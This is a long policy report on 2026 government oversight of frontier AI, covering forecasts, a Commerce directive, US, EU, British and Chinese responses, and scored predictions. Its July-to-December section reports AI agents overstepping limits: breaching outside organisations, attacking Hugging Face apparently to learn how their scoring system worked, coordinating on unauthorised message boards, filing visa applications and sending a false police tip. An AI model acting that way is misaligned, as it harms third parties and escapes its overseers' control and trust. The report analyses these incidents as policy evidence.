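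Commerce's directive took two leading models away from all their users, but it doesn't clearly meet either set of criteria. It fails Polymarket's because Congress passed no bill. It comes closer to Metaculus's, since a licence requirement is a kind of access control and the concern was misuse. But Commerce imposed it by letter under a 2018 statute, and the question requires a new law or an executive order. The letter also named two models instead of setting a capability level. The executive order of 2 June has the right legal form but imposes no requirement. Its disclaimer makes it hard to argue that the order and the letter were parts of a single policy and should count together. Metaculus still had the question open six weeks after the letter.

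### When experts expected a restricted release

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. In wave 9, it asked the panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June, so some people answered before the executive order and some after it, but all before the directive.

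In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of such a restriction by 2030 at 50%. The median expert put it at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as evidence that models were already dangerous enough to restrict. They thought the earliest plausible trigger was a set of EU AI Act powers taking effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that governments don't need to act while companies restrain themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. This last point describes the June directive fairly well, since Commerce acted after the release. But Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview did not prevent the government from intervening with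 its next models.

The institute ruled that the directive did not count, because Fable and Mythos had been released three days before the letter. That is a fair reading of the question, though recalling a model that, by Anthropic's account, reached hundreds of millions of people is arguably more drastic than delaying one.

The institute left the GPT-5.6 case open and said it would watch whether later government action met the criteria. The request fits the criteria in its timing, since it came before the release, and in its reason. It is unclear whether limits that a government requests and a company accepts count as a government restriction, though they do not if the criteria require a legal order.

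A "yes" would be a surprising result for the panel, because OpenAI launched the limited preview 16 days after the survey closed. If the median expert's 25% probability is spread evenly over the period to 2028, the chance of a restriction in those 16 days was under 1%. But the panel members could hardly have anticipated it, since OpenAI's talks with the White House were not public when they answered.

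## July to December 2026: how governments responded to AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. Over the next three months, developers disclosed several more cases of models acting on other people's systems without permission. American officials opened inquiries, signed an accord with six companies, set up a task force and declared that reporting incidents was "not optional". All of these steps were weaker than the directive the Commerce Department had issued to Anthropic a month before the attack. Only two letters from senators and one White House statement were clearly prompted by incidents, and none of the three created an enforceable duty.

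### The incidents

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* summarizes an assessment by the research organization METR that about 700 agents took part.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organizations during safety tests. Meta disclosed a similar breach the following week, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Google has since disclosed one too. Nolan also reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in July while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing them. In Australia, an AI agent gained access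 to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused the websites of several organizations, including government agencies. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one model had filed 20 visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them, and that Philadelphia police had received a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

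### The responses on the oversight scale

The table shows the number of days since 21 July, except for the 9 October statement, which was a response to Anthropic's disclosure that day. Counting from Hugging Face's own disclosure would add five days to the other figures.

| Date | Response | Instrument | Level | Days since disclosure | Incident-driven? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Framework for reviewing models before release | Voluntary and unpublished | 1 | 14 | No, Trump ordered it in June |
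| 9 September | Senate probe of OpenAI | Letter | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary accord | 1 | 70 | Fails the test |
| 30 September | FTC confirms its probe | Investigation | 0 | 71 | No, it began earlier |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement | 0 | 75 | Fails the test |
| 9 October | Demand that companies report incidents | White House statement | 1 | 0 | Yes |
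| 14 October | FTC demands for documents | Civil subpoenas | 2 | 85 | Partly |
| 31 December | Auditors and internal teams due | Accord timetable | 1 | 163 | Follows from the accord |
| 31 January 2027 | Internal standards and board reviews due | Accord timetable | 1 | 194 | Follows from the accord |
| About 1 February 2027 | Force's report due | Report to the President | 0 | 195 | Follows from the Force |

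Australia responded to the Medicare case with a hearing, which also counts as level 0 because a hearing alone puts no duty on a developer.

The Senate probe began with a six-page letter from Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that the letter asked 16 questions, with answers and documents due by 1 October. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Neither senator issued a subpoena, so OpenAI could have ignored both requests without breaking the law.

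The FTC's demands were compulsory. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic more than 50 pages each, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also plans to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later. Because disclosure is required, this counts as level 2, but only towards the peak. The FTC's power comes from general consumer protection law, and no published rule applies that power specifically to AI models.

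The statement of 9 October is the hardest to code. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force called notification and repair of the damage "a critical national security obligation" for all AI companies. But Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders didn't say how they would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The only agreement mentioned in the statement is a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, which appears to be the voluntary accord. On this evidence, the statement belongs at level 1. A coder who accepts that this is an obligation would choose level 2, which would be right if the government ever punishes a company for reporting late.

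Trump announced the Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, among the other members. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. Officials said it would leave industry primarily responsible for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Under its charter, the Force must also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing powers. That review had barely started when the Force made its demand on 9 October.

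On this scale, federal oversight peaked at 2 in these months, down from 5 in June, even though officials were much busier after the attack than before it. The standing level stayed at 1.

A count of AI rules would give a different picture, partly because of an order that Trump signed on the same day as the accord. The order tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order puts no obligation on private companies. Most counts would still include it. The order may also lower later counts, because trackers that search for "artificial intelligence" could miss federal documents that no longer use the term.

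### Which responses pass the test

To count as incident-driven, a response has to follow the incident's disclosure, cite it and be new. Hawley's letter meets all three conditions. He wrote it 14 days after METR published its assessment, and he quoted the assessment's findings about the number of agents and how they coordinated. Van Hollen's request also cited the attack. The statement of 9 October described Anthropic's disclosure in its first sentence, and it told every company to report immediately, which went well beyond the review of incident reporting already on the Force's agenda.

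The FTC's probe began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says that the agency launched it in the summer. Both accounts can be right if the probe began between late June and 21 July. If it began in the last five days of that period, the FTC could have been reacting to Hugging Face's own disclosure, though nothing published suggests this.

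The FTC's document demands are a separate action. Their questions about security incidents may well be a response to what happened in July and afterwards, but the demands are not public, and the account of them comes from an unnamed source. This report classes the demands as "partly" a response to the incidents because the FTC was already investigating these companies and would probably have asked for documents anyway.

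The accord fails the test because it doesn't appear to cite an incident. Neither Arnold & Porter nor Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports any mention of a particular incident in the one-page text. The July attack very likely influenced the accord's commitment that models will not hack or access systems in unintended ways. The Force fails for the same reason. Trump presented it as a sequel to the accord in the post announcing it, which Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes. The test is probably too strict in both cases, since the incidents were the main reason anyone was discussing the subject in September.

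Illinois's law on AI safety audits, SB 315, came too early to be a response to the recent breaches by AI agents. The governor signed it on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, and the legislature had passed it earlier. Crowell & Moring nevertheless include the audits in a wave of state lawmaking that they suggest was partly prompted by concern over those breaches.

California's September laws set up a process for validating AI auditors. They came after the disclosures, but the legislature almost certainly had the bills already, because it normally stops accepting new ones in February. Legislators can rewrite a bill late in the session, and a clause they added in August because of the incidents would count as a separate response, but no such clause is known. The laws don't by themselves raise the state's level, because validating auditors is different from requiring developers to hire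 one.

State attorneys general acted too. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, citing an Axios report from two days earlier that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents. That request could pass the test, depending on how far Florida's action against the company had already gone. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI over a different issue, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

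The Justice Department's new task force shows why timing alone is weak evidence. The memorandum creating it is dated 13 October, four days after the Force's statement. But according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's stated targets are foreign actors, criminal organizations, and people and companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It also takes over the work of a task force announced in January 2026, apparently the one that Trump had ordered to sue states over their AI laws, so part of its work may reduce oversight.

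### The case for self-policing

The administration mainly cites competition with other countries. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because a country that falls behind faces more danger from its adversaries and is less able to deal with it. He expects dialogue with the companies to produce safety mechanisms, as he says it has in other industries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent puts the responsibility on the people at the labs. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that he called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and told the industry to produce solutions.

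Ferguson said in September that the companies were trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors. But The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that he also suggested holding developers liable for harm if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that results in a hack. Such liability would punish damage after it happens without requiring approval in advance, and it would apply to small developers as well as large ones.

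A voluntary promise can also have legal consequences. If a company falsely announces that an outside auditor checks its controls, the FTC could treat the claim as a deceptive practice. Arnold & Porter add that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act against a public company that misled investors in this way. Courts and insurers may come to treat the accord's measures as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed it. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

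The best argument for the accord is its speed. The six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, while Illinois's law, the strictest of any state, does not require audits until 2028. If the companies keep to the timetable, self-policing will produce audits at least a year before that law does.

According to CNA, the companies must name an internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December, but they have until 31 January to put minimum standards for those controls in place. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have to wait a month for the standards to audit against.

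### The case against it

The secret framework of 4 August drew criticism both from people who think the administration is doing too little and from people who think it is doing too much. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither phrase was clearly defined. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said the rulebook can't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's approach.

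The framework seems to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. This spares their developers a review, but smaller companies complain that it could push customers towards competitors with government approval. The framework would also not cover the Chinese open models that worry US officials most.

Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. Self-policing depends on companies acting on misbehavior they know about, and if Hawley is right, OpenAI failed to do so. The published evidence doesn't settle whether he is. MeriTalk notes that the agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, but METR focused on one week in July and did not determine when OpenAI found out.

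Hawley's complaint about access is stronger. METR and its partner Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for six days. He wrote that the team could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about the model. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so it was probably more independent than auditors hired by companies under the accord will be. An auditor can report only on what the company lets it see, and the accord's published terms do not include a right of access.

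The October disclosure also shows how slow voluntary reporting can be. Anthropic's model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The company discovered the cases in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, roughly two weeks later. That is close to the 15 days that California's SB 53 allows for reporting critical safety incidents and well over the 72 hours allowed by New York's RAISE Act, though visa forms that nobody processed probably would not meet either law's definition of a serious incident. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the cases. Reporting deadlines cannot shorten that period, but the better monitoring promised in the accord might.

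The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly and set standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between companies to slow AI development.

### Speed and strength compared with other industries

By the end of 2026, a little over five months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. The fastest of the five disaster laws examined earlier, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, took eight months, and the median was 17. Congress has passed no law in response to the incidents, but given those times, that is almost no evidence that it won't. The Senate letters arrived in seven weeks, which fits the finding that disasters lead to attention and hearings much more reliably than to laws.

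The agencies' response to an attack on a real company is more surprising, because none of them did anything comparable to two earlier interventions. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and in June the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline within hours over a jailbreak with no reported victim.

One likely reason is that the available power, an export control like the one in June, would have changed little. According to CNA, OpenAI said that the July activity came mainly from an internal research model that it never intended to release. No federal rule covers how a developer tests a model on its own premises. The August framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the government's review, but only after the developer has chosen to submit the model.

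In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did poorly in safety tests. This restraint may have eased the pressure on officials, as some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected.

### The warning-shot dispute after the incidents

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the dispute because it publicly displayed misalignment, which the narrower definition of a warning shot requires. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the system that scored the agents worked, which OpenAI had not asked them to do.

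OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the incident was an important moment for AI safety and a warning about the risks of more capable systems, whereas Gwern had expected sceptics to dismiss such an event as a bug. But in October Bessent was still calling warnings of existential risk alarmist. People largely agreed about what had happened but disagreed about its implications, which is close to what Gwern meant by calling a warning shot a conclusion.

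Events since July mostly support Nate Soares's doubts about governments. No new federal rule binds a frontier developer, and Walker says the accord's terms are similar to what the companies were already doing. The commenter quanticle's prediction that officials would accept more risk to stay ahead of China also looks right. Trump gave the Force the job of keeping America in the lead, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the Force seems more concerned with that than with regulation.

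Soares's opponents can point to how much the administration's statements have changed. On his first day in office, Trump revoked a requirement to report training runs. 21 months later, his officials told companies that they must report incidents immediately. Within a day of each other, senators from both parties demanded answers. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited by CBS News, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control. Under Kingdon's theory, this public mood could matter later, even though it has produced nothing binding yet.

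Soares's verdict on the pandemic campaign, "approximately nothing", would be too harsh for the response to these incidents, since the FTC is using compulsory powers and the White House has at least claimed one. But he asked whether governments would do enough to prevent a catastrophe, and demanding reports without a penalty falls far short of that. The objection that he judged the pandemic campaign too early applies even more to a judgment made after five months. These incidents also caused little visible damage to the public, so they are fair evidence of how governments react to a small warning shot but much weaker evidence of how they would react to a large one.

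## Europe, Britain and China: announced rules and what arrived

Official timetables are forecasts too, although the people who write them can help make them come true. Dates already written into law have proved much more reliable than promises to legislate. The European Commission gained the power to restrict or withdraw frontier models in the EU on 2 August 2026, the date legislators had set two years earlier. Britain's government promised a law on the most powerful models in July 2024 but has not introduced a bill. China has made developers register public AI services since 2023, and its rules have taken effect within months of the first draft.

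### The AI Act's timetable

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and hoped it would enter into force around the end of 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position only in December 2022, reached a provisional deal with the European Parliament a year later, and gave its final approval on 21 May 2024. By then the text included rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal had lacked, so nobody could have predicted Europe's frontier rules from the proposal alone.

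The timetable slipped even near the end. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), drawn up that March, expected publication in May and the first bans in December. According to the European Parliament (2024), the Act was published on 12 July. It entered into force 20 days later, and its main start dates count from then, so the delay pushed them all back.

The table compares these plans with what happened. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original start dates for general-purpose models and AI systems, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

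| Step | Planned date | Actual or current date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | Around the end of 2022 | 1 August 2024 | About 19 months |
| Publication | May 2024 | 12 July 2024 | 6 to 10 weeks |
| First bans | December 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 1 to 2 months |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 weeks |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
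| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Duties for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | None |

The last ban came from the same package of amendments that postponed the high-risk duties. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on time.

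The EU's duties on high-risk systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, are separate from its duties on frontier models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The amendments delaying them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the duties would have begun. For eight months, forecasters knew that the EU wanted a delay but not whether it would finish the legislation in time.

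Once the Act was law, the EU kept every start date that mattered for frontier developers. The duties began on schedule even though the code of practice, which shows developers one way to comply, came ten weeks late.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. But the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone over these duties until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up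 to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

The Commission first used its powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. In one, the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely right, because his firm represents developers and 29 August was a Saturday.

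These requests don't clearly count as a response to the summer's incidents, since neither account says the requests cited any. The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic do count. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that investigation on 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI's disclosure and on the same day as the FTC's demands. The Commission had new powers written for the purpose but was not noticeably faster than the FTC, which used general consumer law, though it had been talking to both companies since July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said that both had told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew.

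In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

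Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Its sources are anonymous, and a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. No fine or order against a model developer is known.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer has no duty to prevent an escape until one has happened, which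 seems odd for a safety rule. Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the incidents could show the companies failed to assess the risks of internal research. The Act's duty to assess risks does mention risks from developing a model, but the argument is harder to apply to OpenAI's unreleased research model.

The Commission also faces pressure from both sides. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and he threatened retaliation after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which organized an earlier letter with other groups, told Soares that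 the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The six-month mark is 2 February 2027.

### What European experts wanted and what they expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 experts on European AI governance in mid-2024. It used a two-round Policy Delphi, a type of survey that maps disagreements among experts instead of pushing them towards a consensus. In the first round, 22 experts rated eight statements from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and desirability. The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

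| Statement | Likely | Desirable | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving regulatory gaps | 4.18 | 1.67 | Fits so far |
| Safety concerns will severely restrict larger and more capable models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 | Only brief American restrictions |
| Treaties or global bodies will provide robust AI governance by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 | None yet |
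| The AI Act's risk-based approach will prove future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 | Too early, with the high-risk duties postponed |
| The EU's AI Office will become a powerful, well-resourced agency within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 | Has the powers, but few staff |

The experts rated the last four statements as more desirable than likely, and nothing so far suggests that they were too pessimistic. Global governance is the clearest case. Its desirability rating was almost 1.5 points higher than its likelihood rating, and the EU is still trying to persuade the United States to join a global agreement. Uuk reports that the EU hopes the US midterm results will help.

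By 2025, Ojanen and colleagues considered the survey confirmed because large models faced no safety restrictions. The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic qualifies that conclusion, but it lasted 18 days and applied to one company, whereas the survey statement described severe restrictions on larger models in general.

In the second round, the experts considered what would keep the AI Act effective as the technology changed. They put the most weight on adequate enforcement resources, which 67% called very important. Special test environments for new products, which the EU has promoted, came last. The emphasis on resources looks sensible now, because the unit evaluating frontier models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

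The survey can't be scored like probability forecasts. A rating of 3 could mean a 50% chance or that the expert had no view, and phrases such as "severely restricted" are too open to interpretation. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, which may partly explain why 80% rejected continued reliance on self-regulation. None of the eight statements addressed whether the Act's duties would start on time, so the survey couldn't show whether the experts expected the postponement, probably the biggest change to the Act in the next two years.

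It is still a good idea for other forecasting surveys to ask how desirable an outcome is, because an expert who has separately recorded that a treaty would be excellent may find it easier to admit that it is unlikely.

### Britain's missing bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's legislative plans, Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that a draft bill was due by the end of that year, but none appeared.

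Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reports that Britain's original, narrow bill would have required companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute for testing. The government delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. By mid-2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was planning a "comprehensive" bill for the next session of Parliament that would also cover copyright. The wider scope made legislation less likely, because ministers now had to settle a bitter dispute with musicians and other artists before they could regulate frontier models. A consultation announced for late 2025 had not appeared by spring 2026.

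Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* finds no movement on an AI bill under Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in 2026. After the summer's incidents, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says he plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, noted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered no timetable and no obligation on developers. Any duty to report might fall only on the essential services that suffer an attack.

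On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always remain in control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plans for a cabinet committee, new international standards and a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It mentions the cyber bill but no frontier AI bill, so the draft promised for the end of 2024 is two years late.

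The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a much stronger bill in September 2026. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines partly by an AI system's ability to neutralise or circumvent human authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) adds that the bill would restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could be used to build such a system. The bill would reach level 4 if Parliament passed it, but it is a private member's bill without government support, and such bills rarely become law.

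### China's rules before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect four months later, on 15 August. They require providers to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Officials test the model during registration, and developers normally have to wait for approval before launching the service publicly.

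Under a 2024 technical standard, developers prepare at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Most of the risks concern what a model says, such as content that threatens the state or discriminates against a group. The review is therefore strict but does little to test whether a model could break into computers. The Measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an internal research model.

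The regulator published draft rules for human-like services, such as AI companions, in December 2025. The draft required a security assessment before launch and another once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, less than seven months after the draft. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached.

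China's announcements about legislation have been less reliable. The State Council, its cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. Forecasts based on the regulator's drafts would have done well, but trusting the State Council's plans would have led to much the same mistake as believing the King's Speech.

### Oversight levels, and whether a schedule helps

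| Government | Standing level, December 2026 | Peak level in 2026 | Basis for the standing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 4 | 4 | Commission's power to restrict or withdraw models |
| Britain | 1 | 1 | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute |
| China | 4 | At least 4 | Registration before public launch |
| United States (federal) | 1 | 5 | Voluntary framework and accord |

The EU reached level 3 in August 2025, when developers' duties to evaluate their models took effect. A strict coder might date level 3 to August 2026, because nobody could enforce those duties before then, but a rule only has to be in force to count toward the standing level. China's peak is uncertain because a refusal to register a model would not normally become public.

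Scheduled escalation has been easier to forecast than escalation in the United States. Someone who copied the EU's published dates in August 2024 would have predicted both rises in its level to the day, but no published schedule would have helped predict the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's panel members who looked to the EU's August powers were seven weeks too late.

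The advantage comes from what happens if politicians do nothing. Once the AI Act was law, its duties would begin unless the EU passed another law to stop them, which it did for high-risk systems six days before they were due to begin. In Britain, if politicians do nothing, there is no bill. The same distinction applies in America, where SB 53 took effect on schedule and Colorado's legislature had to vote to delay its AI law.

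A schedule shows when officials will gain a power but not when they will use it. Whether the Commission ever withdraws a model depends on its lawyers, its relations with Washington and what the companies disclose next. A rise to level 5 in Europe is therefore about as hard to forecast as one in the United States.

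## How accurate the forecasts were

Fourteen forecasts of government action on AI have a date, a probability and an outcome, and their average Brier score is 0.15. That is better than always predicting that nothing will happen. It is also better than giving every question a 30% chance, unless one debatable question about export controls is resolved the other way. The fourteen questions depended on about six separate events, so they provide less evidence than fourteen independent forecasts would. Annual prediction lists and scenarios are harder to grade, and the longest-running list is self-graded, with rather generous grades.

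### Fourteen scored forecasts

The table uses the earliest dated probability known for each question, because the last one before a question closes is usually weak evidence of skill. In Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), for instance, the 118 forecasters finished at 1%, which would earn an almost perfect Brier score. Metaculus also scores the crowd over the whole time the question was open, from 6 August to 30 September, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and constant, correct certainty earns 100. The crowd earned 19.9, about the same as a constant 57% chance of "no".

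Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, reports the workshop medians in the first two rows.

| Question | Forecaster | Date | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US requires reporting of large training runs by 2026 | Workshop | Spring 2023 | 15% | Yes | 0.7225 |
| US limits computing for training runs by 2025, with no AI catastrophe first | Workshop | Spring 2023 | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
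| SB 1047 becomes law | Manifold | 20 September 2024 | 23% | No | 0.0529 |
| US or California licenses the training of large models before 2026 | Metaculus | October 2024 | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| US caps total computing capacity before 2026 | Metaculus | October 2024 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| US makes large buyers of GPUs report their use before 2026 | Metaculus | December 2024 | 21% | No | 0.0441 |
| US puts export controls on some generative AI software before 2026 | Metaculus | January 2025 | 75% | Probably yes | 0.0625 |
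| US bars some named foreign entities from AI models before 2026 | Metaculus | January 2025 | 35% | No | 0.1225 |
| US bars all foreign users, with licensed exceptions, before 2026 | Metaculus | January 2025 | 7% | No | 0.0049 |
| California enacts an AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold | 31 January 2025 | 51% | Yes | 0.2401 |
| New York enacts an AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold | 31 January 2025 | 25% | Yes | 0.5625 |
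| Congress passes a bill on AI regulation before 2026 | Metaculus | Late January 2025 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Congress passes a law that substantively regulates AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1 May 2025 | About 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| US adopts new export controls on chips, cloud access or model weights, May to December 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 9 May 2025 | 55% | No | 0.3025 |

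Traders were right that SB 1047 would probably fail. They gave it a 23% chance, so the score is (0.23 − 0)² = 0.0529. The least accurate forecast was the workshop's 15% chance of a reporting duty, which Biden's order then created. Its score is (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225, a third of the total.

The average leaves out several forecasts that lack a usable date. Including an undated Manifold price of 66% that Trump would keep the AI diffusion controls would raise it to 0.17. In Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), 106 forecasters gave Biden's reporting requirement a 15% chance of lasting to the end of 2025, but the question's recorded closing date is more than nine months after Trump revoked the order. Polymarket's question on a federal AI safety bill resolved "no", according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. Struct lists 499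 traders and $110,000 in volume for that question, but no price from early 2025 is known.

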